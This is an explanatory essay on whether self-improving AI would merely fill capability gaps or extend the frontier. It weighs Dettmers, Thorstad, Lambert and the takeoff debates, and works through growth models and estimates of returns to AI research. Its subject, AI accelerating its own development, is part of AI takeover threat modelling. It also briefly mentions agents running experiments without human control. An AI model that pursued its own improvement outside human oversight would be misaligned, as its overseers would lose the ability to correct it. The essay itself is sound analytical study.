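# Would superintelligence fill capability gaps or extend the frontier? Self-improvement under resource constraints

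## What would it mean to fill gaps or to extend the frontier?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to help develop better AI. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up until AI far exceeds human abilities, but others doubt it. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that each improvement requires resources and yields less than the one before, so a superintelligence would mostly fill gaps in what is already possible rather than extend the frontier.

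Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence goes beyond that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Even if a system met that high standard, people could still dispute whether it had filled gaps or extended the frontier, because "frontier" can mean at least three things.

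### Three frontiers

The human frontier is the best that any person can do at a task. The knowledge frontier is the best result or method that any person, team or machine has. The efficiency frontier is the most performance that anyone can get from a given amount of resources, such as a day's work or an hour on a particular computer.

Suppose a courier has sixty parcels to deliver. The best driver in town plans the round by eye and finishes in five hours. A logistics firm abroad has a method that would cut the round to four hours, but it runs overnight on a large computer. Then a programmer writes an app that finds a route of four hours and five minutes in a few seconds on a phone. The app extends the human frontier because it beats every driver. It only fills a gap relative to the knowledge frontier, because the firm abroad could already find a slightly better route. It also extends the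 efficiency frontier, because no earlier method found so good a route with so little computing. A computer scientist might fairly object that the fast method is itself new knowledge, so the classification depends on what one chooses to count as knowledge. No app can cut the round below the shortest time the streets allow.

Progress in AI research can also be read both ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A new model that merely equals GPT-2 adds nothing to what AI can do, but matching it with one seven-hundredth of the training is a large advance in efficiency. Developers can also use the saving to train a bigger model, which turns efficiency into new ability. Genewein and colleagues attribute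 most such savings to many small changes that add up, and few to breakthroughs.

Filling gaps means bringing AI up to a level already reached elsewhere, or making easy improvements, without raising the best achievable level much. Extending the frontier means going beyond what any person or team knows or can do, and beyond what any existing system can do. The line between the two is not sharp, because a long enough series of easy improvements could raise the best achievable level a great deal, and would then no longer count as gap-filling.

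### From Good's machine to the takeoff debate

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea of runaway self-improvement in lectures in 1949. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, recounts that von Neumann thought machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build more complex ones. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote, usually with the date 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation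 Forethought, spells out the repetition this argument relies on. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its builder. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some reserve the term for AI that does all the research by itself. The Forethought paper also includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. This wider usage has the advantage of leaving open whether self-improvement leads to an explosion.

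In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky argued that past rates of growth are a poor guide to an AI that can rewrite its own design. Science builds on science, but the brain that does the work is the same organ that invented farming, whereas such an AI would improve the very thing that does the improving. To the objection that each equal gain might need exponentially more rewriting, he answered that evolution had produced the human brain under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. Hanson compared the idea to an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to take over the world with tools that improve one another. He wrote that such bursts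 of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 and meant to use its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Neither man's evidence directly covers an AI that redesigns itself. Engelbart's tools did not change the minds of their users, as Yudkowsky expected AI to do, and the pace of evolution may be little help in judging how much work engineering takes.

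Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for the gradualist side. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across many actors. He thinks the latter more likely, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the argument that followed. Christiano held that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies away; at 1.001 it keeps growing, though the two reactors are nearly identical. The post calls the comparison confusing, because AI research has no counterpart to the loss of neutrons, and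 offers a plainer one. In it, a man who can edit his own brain needs a year to find a first change that makes him slightly cleverer. The second change may take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now cleverer. An intelligence explosion requires the gain in cleverness to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding changes.

### Fast, slow and neither

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and the debate is about how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme Hanson discussed on his blog Overcoming Bias, counts minutes, hours or days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much quicker than Bostrom's, so the labels can mislead a newcomer. World output now takes around 25 years to double, and Christiano predicts that it will double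 within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, whose model that post reviews, predicted about three years between AI that can do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

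Neither camp denies that AI can help to build AI. Christiano wrote that this will lead to runaway growth, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what comes before it. Hanson accepted that smarter machines may greatly raise economic growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports that Hanson had even forecast a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. But Hanson doubted that there would be a "local" explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources outgrows everybody else within weeks. He saw no reason why feedback should favour one project so heavily when the rest of the world is also innovating as hard as it can.

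A good argument for a slow takeoff therefore does not by itself support gap-filling. Dettmers's position, if correct, counts against Christiano and Hanson as well as Yudkowsky, since all three expect machine intelligence to speed up progress substantially.

### Three patterns of growth

Progress that contributes to further progress can slow down, hold a steady exponential pace or accelerate. The example below shows how much these paths differ, using a measure of AI progress such as algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given level of performance requires). The first doubling takes one year in each case, and the later doubling times are invented for illustration.

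| Pattern | Time for each successive doubling | Time until a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years and so on | 1,023 years |
| Steady exponential | 1 year every time | 10 years |
| Accelerating | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on | just under 2 years |

Slowing growth need not stop. In the slowing example, the curve eventually passes every level, but the waits keep getting longer. In the accelerating example, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, which is physically impossible. The Forethought paper treats such a result as a sign that the model will break down before growth becomes infinite, because some limit will flatten the curve into an S shape. The curve might still climb many orders of magnitude before it flattens. The paper also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, so "accelerating"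 includes milder cases than the one in the table.

Rapid progress alone does not show which pattern AI would follow if only its own feedback drove it. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent annual growth at roughly 1.5 times for computing per dollar, 2.5 times for spending on hardware and 3 times for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to more than tenfold a year. Investors fund a good part of that growth. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as a process in which AI can speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware.

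### Why full automation is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues show why a machine able to do all the design work would not necessarily set off an explosion, although Good assumed it would. Suppose a laboratory replaces all of its thousand human researchers with a thousand AI systems that do the same work at the same cost. Research continues at the same speed. Then the systems make a discovery that improves them all, so that the thousand do the work of eleven hundred. If the next discovery of equal value takes 5% more work than the last, it will take less time. If it takes 20% more work, it will take more time, and if that ratio persists, each later discovery will take longer still.

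Yudkowsky described a world of this kind as one possible outcome, though he did not expect it. In it, engineers build AI as able as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of such machines achieve only a little more than one would. The scenario is logically consistent, so ruling it out requires evidence about how quickly research gets harder.

A second obstacle is a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process no matter how much the others improve. The laboratory in the example could copy its AI researchers, but the copies would need chips to run on.

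### What the research uses up

Compute, or computing power, has three main uses. Training compute is used to make a model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, for instance by training small models with and without a proposed change. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, including one that works as a researcher. These uses compete when they share the same chips. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips doubles the number of AI researchers it runs, it has fewer chips left to test what they propose.

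More chips would ease the conflict, but they need energy and money, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of either could limit the growth of compute. They also discuss a shortage of good training data, but cite work suggesting that algorithmic progress mostly reduces the amount of data needed. Human labour stays scarce as long as AI can do only part of the research, for example if it lacks the "taste" to judge which ideas are worth testing.

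Time is also a resource, though participants in the early debate tended to treat it as part of the question of intelligence. In Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because its growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Without that dependence, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same factor. For AI, one round of the self-improvement loop means designing, training and testing a new system. The Forethought paper calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks towards zero.

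## Why might a superintelligence only fill gaps?

The case for gap-filling starts from these costs, which Dettmers had encountered in his own work. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recounts that he was an expert in quantization, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. He left the field in August 2024, partly because he saw efficiency research running into diminishing returns. In December 2025 he published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which applies the same lesson to technology in general and then to any AI that tries to improve itself.

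### The argument

The essay also covers robots, chips and the rivalry between the United States and China. Its case against runaway self-improvement takes up only a few sentences near the end, and they depend on claims from earlier in the essay. In order, the reasoning runs:

1. Computation is physical. An AI is a machine that moves and transforms information, so physical limits apply to it as they do to a brain.
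2. Improving any system takes resources.
3. Equal steps of improvement take exponentially growing resources.
4. A superintelligence might use resources better than people do, but its improvements would still follow this rule.
5. Turning to a fresh, unrelated problem brings new gains, but these soon diminish too.

Therefore a superintelligence would fill gaps in capability and improve by increments. It would not run away or extend the frontier.

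Dettmers supports the claim about physics by comparing computers to brains. The food an animal can find limits how many neurons it can feed. Cooking raised that limit for humans by making food easier to digest, but he thinks we have reached the new one. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not absorb enough if both were bigger. He believes digital computers are close to a similar limit. The comparison seems weak, since a data centre can draw far more energy than a gut can absorb. Jeff Brower, commenting on Dettmers's essay, wrote that the brain does on 40 watts what takes AI megawatts. If so, computers are far from the best that physics allows, even if nobody yet knows how to reach it.

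The claim about exponential cost matters more to the argument, and Dettmers gives two reasons for it. The first is that physical resources get in one another's way when gathered in one place. The second is that ideas overlap. Two independent ideas can together achieve ten times what either would alone, but most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones and add little. In AI, he gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the state-space model, which looks very different but also addresses how a model combines distant pieces of information. He therefore expects minimal gains from further variations. He also points to particle physics, where experiments costing billions have ruled out theories without showing what should replace the current one.

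Dettmers mentions studies of progress in many fields without naming any, and physics may be an unusually hard case. The philosopher David Thorstad offers better evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), and a forum post, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, quotes two of his examples. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

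These figures make rising costs believable. But AI research differs from drug discovery and wheat breeding because its product can do some of the research. A new drug or wheat variety does not usually make anyone better at developing the next one.

### What the argument leaves out

Even if all five premises are true, a runaway could still happen, because the premises cover the resources each improvement requires but not those it adds. An improvement to AI can increase the effective resources of the project that made it, meaning the amount of research the project can do with its chips and money. A more efficient model lets a laboratory run more copies on the same chips, and a smarter one may waste fewer experiments.

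Suppose each improvement to a project needs twice as much research as the one before. If each improvement also triples the research the project can do in a month, the first takes 12 months, the second 8 and the third a little over 5. If each improvement raises that capacity by half, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months. The research needed grows exponentially in both cases, as Dettmers says it must, but progress slows only in the second.

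The argument therefore also needs the premise that improvements do not increase effective resources fast enough to outpace the growing amount each further improvement requires. The case against a runaway is valid with this premise, but without it Dettmers has shown only that self-improvement requires more and more resources, which a believer in the intelligence explosion can accept.

On Dettmers's own account, rising costs did not hold AI back as long as something else grew to offset them. He writes that for years GPUs, the chips that run most AI, improved exponentially and cancelled out the exponential cost of building better models, so roughly steady spending produced steady progress. He thinks this has ended because the chips have stopped improving in any way that matters. Chip makers supplied that growth, but in runaway self-improvement AI would have to supply the growth itself.

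His later work contains a small loop of this kind. Dettmers and a few colleagues trained a coding agent, an AI that works through programming tasks by itself, with only 32 GPUs. They found cheaper ways to generate training examples, which let them run experiments faster and so speed up their progress. He calls this a "flywheel". The result was mostly gap-filling. Their fairly small model matched the larger model whose output it had learned from, but both remained behind the best available. With enough training on a company's private code, the small model could beat the larger one on that code, because the larger one had never seen it. People drove every step of this loop, so it is poor evidence for runaway self-improvement, but it does suggest that savings can feed back into research even when resources are tight.

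Dettmers could defend the missing premise in two ways. The first is to argue that the resources that count are physical. In a January 2026 post, he says that even if agents could do everything, they could not do everything at once, because the supply of GPUs is finite. He was explaining why people will keep directing agents, but the point also applies to research. Better software does not manufacture chips, but it does increase how much each chip can do. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a 700-fold saving of this kind for matching GPT-2.

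The other defence is that there is little efficiency left to gain. Dettmers considers the transformer close to physically optimal, and the problem of running finished models efficiently largely solved. If he is right, the self-improvement loop will run out of improvements, regardless of the resources each one requires. But then the argument depends on how near AI is to its limits, and the rule about exponential resource needs adds little to it. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, disagrees that so little is left to gain. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply that developers leave most of the capacity of existing chips unused. When the two discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they still differed over hardware but agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

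Fu's reply does not directly address the claim that rising costs would prevent a runaway. Researchers who model takeoff have studied that claim closely, though not in response to Dettmers, and some of their results support the sceptics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Many sceptics in that debate also concede more than Dettmers does. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they agree that AI will speed up AI progress but expect harder problems or scarce compute to keep the feedback from becoming explosive.

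The argument is also incomplete, because even if runaway self-improvement is impossible, slower self-improvement may still extend the frontier. Progress that slows and takes more resources can still produce results that nobody had before. To show that a superintelligence would only fill gaps, Dettmers would have to show that every improvement it had the resources to make lies at or below the best that people and machines can already do. He might reply that by "extending the frontier" he meant moving it a long way. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify how far the frontier would have to move.

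### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad's conclusion is more cautious than Dettmers's. Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy, whereas Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions". Thorstad defines this hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A defender of the hypothesis could answer Thorstad with better evidence, but answering Dettmers would require showing that he is wrong about the limits.

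Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict a long period of accelerating growth, because he considers that claim extraordinary. A commenter under the *Summary* disagreed, citing work by David Roodman which suggests that growth has accelerated over the long run. If so, more acceleration would continue an old pattern. The commenter admitted that this does not imply an intelligence explosion. The economic record seems enough to make acceleration conceivable, but it is weak evidence about how well an AI would redesign itself.

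Thorstad also argues, much as Dettmers does, that good ideas become harder to find, that chips run into physical limits, and that a single slow component can hold up a whole system. Thorstad adds that even a slight rise in difficulty compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad's most distinctive objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. An AI that kept doubling its computing power might therefore gain intelligence only at a steady rate.

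However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. So as a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds is obviously the true measure of intelligence, and Dettmers's rule that linear improvements need exponential resources has the same problem.

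The commenter who cited Roodman suggested avoiding this problem by measuring what it costs to get a person-year of research from AI, instead of measuring intelligence. If investment in AI research lowers that cost fast enough, the amount of research could accelerate on any scale. The commenter granted that this would not show that AI becomes vastly smarter than people, but there would be vastly more intellectual work. The commenter also disagreed with one of Thorstad's blog posts, where he inferred that progress must slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. Dettmers makes a similar inference. The commenter replied that research output can grow faster than the difficulty, and added that Thorstad's paper avoids the mistake.

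The paper also responds to two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. One comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who was not far above the average person but helped create the computer. According to the *Summary*, Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the early days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and that Turing may have been a better designer than his peers without being more intelligent.

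Bostrom compares the effort going into better AI, which he calls optimization power, with recalcitrance, the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. He inferred from the history of hardware and software that machine intelligence had been doubling every eighteen months, which would imply falling recalcitrance. Thorstad objects that this confuses computing power with intelligence, and that recalcitrance, measured by results, has been rising. This is a good objection to Bostrom's figure, but intelligence can still accelerate despite rising recalcitrance if the effort rises faster.

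Chalmers's version of the hypothesis requires the acceleration to continue until machines surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice. In the discussion under the *Summary*, one participant compared a shorter burst to the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Another replied that the break comes as soon as humans are no longer the smartest agents. A burst that soon died down might still carry AI well beyond any human expert, so Thorstad could be right that sustained acceleration is unlikely even if Dettmers is wrong about gap-filling.

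### Friction inside the laboratory

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees the obstacles in the daily work of AI research. His *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI makes research up to a hundred times faster within a few years. Lambert expects AI to become good at rapid trial and error against a narrow target, such as fewer errors in predicting text. But he thinks many advances come from exploring data and taking a risk on a hunch. While building Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

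He also proposes an economic test. If a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research over serving customers, but he saw no such shift.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, replied in the comments on Interconnects that *AI 2027* largely agrees with Lambert about narrow automation. In that scenario, AI that automates only programming speeds up research fivefold, while Greenblatt expected about threefold. The 25-fold speed-up comes with AI that matches the best researchers at the whole job, including having good hunches. Greenblatt guessed that people working without AI's help would need three to ten years to get from the first kind of AI to the second. For comparison, he noted that the field took ten years to get from AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to GPT-4.

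Greenblatt accepted that the way companies divide their chips is some evidence of low returns to research, but thought that full automation might change this. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so AI researchers who sped that up could pay for themselves. He also stated an optimistic version of the premise missing from Dettmers's argument. If a software-driven explosion is possible at all, he wrote, diminishing returns will be "outpaced by ever more effective and smarter AI researchers". That sentence describes what an explosion would require, but gives no evidence that AI will meet the requirement.

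In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, Lambert concedes more than he had before. He accepts that AI systems already improve themselves, that they are automating engineering, and that basic model research will follow. But he argues that for self-improvement to run away, AI must also be able to keep producing its own successors, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

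Part of the friction comes from running many agents at once. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which, if a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, extra workers can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anybody can think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. One commenter under *Rebooting the singularity* observed that a company hiring more engineers has to settle for weaker ones, while copies of an excellent engineer stay excellent. Another agreed that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected the benefit to shrink as more copies were added.

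Amdahl's law limits the speedup only for a given division of work between people and AI. If AI learns to choose the tasks and judge the results, less of the work waits for people and the limit rises. A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction he described was structural or just today's bottleneck. Another wondered whether researchers could recast much of their work as tasks that are easy to check, which would let agents multiply with little friction. Lambert thinks AI will run into the coordination problem too, and that the best researchers are valuable for their intuition and their ability to manage complexity. He remembers a wave of enthusiasm for automated machine learning during his doctorate that never changed his job. Greenblatt said nearly the opposite on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that AI is especially good at AI research because the companies try so hard to make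 it so.

Lambert also doubts that companies will let AI agents run experiments on billions of dollars' worth of computing without human control, since executives and research leaders compete over every large allocation. He considers this a very minor constraint on its own.

Both of Lambert's essays quote a Wikipedia passage on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder as science progresses. The passage also cites a study which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is a doubtful measure of progress, because patent counts also depend on law and business habits. Lambert's own experience of training models is more persuasive, at least about the kind of AI he has worked with.

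Lambert's view is close to gap-filling, but his reasons differ from Dettmers's. He expects AI to become extremely good at making improvements that are already within reach, but doubts that it will produce the new approaches that open up whole categories of ability, such as learning continually from experience. His forecast covers the next few years, while Dettmers derives his limit from physics and means it to hold for any superintelligence. Lambert thinks AI could still become a substitute for most remote workers in those few years.

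## Can self-improvement run away if each gain costs more than the last?

Self-improvement can run away, provided each gain adds enough research capacity to make up for the extra effort the next one takes. Researchers usually make this condition exact with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady progress takes ever more researchers. This would explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Later authors replaced the human researchers in the model with AI to study a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software alone keeps speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

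### The growth equation

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the central equation of Jones's model as:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

In the simplest application to AI, the symbols mean the following:

- A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a given amount of compute can do.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is the research effort under way at that moment.
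- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda), above 0 and at most 1, allows for crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta), above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the more research each further doubling of A requires.

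If people do all the research, a rise in A does not directly add to R. If AI does all of it, the amount of research depends on how much compute the AI has and how efficiently it uses that compute, so R = C × A, where C is compute. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With a fixed stock of chips, A is the only thing in that expression that changes. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

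People can try to measure this ratio, r, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. At exactly r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so the pace stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research, λ = 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8, about 19% more.

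| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Returns diminish in every column. Each doubling takes 78% more research than the last at r = 1.2, and 138% more at r = 0.8. The AI workforce grows by 100% each time, which is enough to outpace the added research at r = 1.2 but not at r = 0.8, so only the first case runs away. Its doubling times add up to a little over nine years, and under the equation infinitely many doublings would occur in that period.

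In these terms, the premise missing from Dettmers's argument is that r is below 1, or soon will be.

### Estimating r from past research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to find out which side of the threshold AI is on. They ask what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing once AI could do every task in AI research. Nobody can observe that moment yet, but r relates research to results whether humans or AI do the research, so they estimate it by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which human research effort has grown.

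Their most relevant data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured how the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell over the years, and used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

A broader comparison gave a figure of about 4. Across many kinds of algorithm, inside and outside AI, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Close to half the kinds of algorithm in that study had hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have changed the median, and therefore the figure, substantially. Eth and Davidson advise treating this result with particular caution.

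They then adjust for what such figures omit. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, and software research also gives AI new abilities, besides reducing the computing power needed for old ones. They think each of these might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between about 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

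Self-improvement that eventually peters out could still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation shortens the first doubling to one month and that r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five together give a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the yearly gain of today's leading systems from better software, better chips and more spending combined. If r is 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Over the first few months, the initial speed matters about as much as the value of r.

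### How much progress in how little time?

About four months later, Davidson returned to the question with Tom Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They examined how fast progress would become and how far it would go before it died down. Their scenario replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the thinking done in research by 900.

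They do not expect progress to speed up by anything like 900 times, because the new researchers would crowd one another and share a fixed supply of compute. They assume software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. One of their sources is a survey of only five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

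For r they start from the same image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step.

| Consideration | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning and other work after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers on which to find new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
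| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps rest on data. Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2 in the first adjustment because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They based the step from 3 to 1.7 on an OpenAI study, which found that the efficiency of reaching a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch's analysis. Other steps are little more than informed guesses. The upward adjustments nearly triple the original number and the downward ones then cut that larger number by 70%, so a modest change to any adjustment could push the final estimate below 1.

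Davidson and Houlden allow for this by running many simulations with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, about 58% of the range lies above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial boost therefore depends largely on the range they chose.

Their headline result, which is separate from the earlier 60% figure, is an approximately 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year at about 20%. A "year of progress" means a year of progress at the recent rate from software and compute together. Since they attribute half of that to software, three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvement.

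This result does not require r to be above 1. If full automation made software improve eight times as fast and the pace then stayed level, one year would bring eight years of software improvement, or four years of overall progress. Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump in research effort, which is compatible with strongly diminishing returns.

The feedback is weaker in this model than in the worked example. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and assume that thinking accounts for half of software progress and compute for experiments accounts for the rest. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, compared with 11% in the worked example. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, but crowding and the need for experiments make the acceleration more gradual.

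They represent the fizzle by putting a ceiling on how good software can get. Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency above the first fully automated systems. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. Progress then slows, although it may remain much faster than today for some time. They admit that this pattern could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far below the ceiling if large gains need enormous experiments, or might hold up until software is nearly perfect.

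One version of the model addresses the worry that weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. In this version, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, presumably because it starts earlier, when r is higher and there is more room for improvement. In every version, Davidson and Houlden found a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year implausible without some radically new approach to AI. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

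### Why the estimates of r differ

Other estimates also fall near the threshold. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the Epoch AI essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers to gauge research effort. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Tadepalli looked at how much compute finished models need to run, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support.

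| Domain | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, as cited by Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running finished models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch's central estimates for three areas further from today's leading AI: 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (where AI learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for solvers of logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. Most central estimates are above 1, but the range for language models is the only one in the table that lies entirely above 1, and those figures have their own problems.

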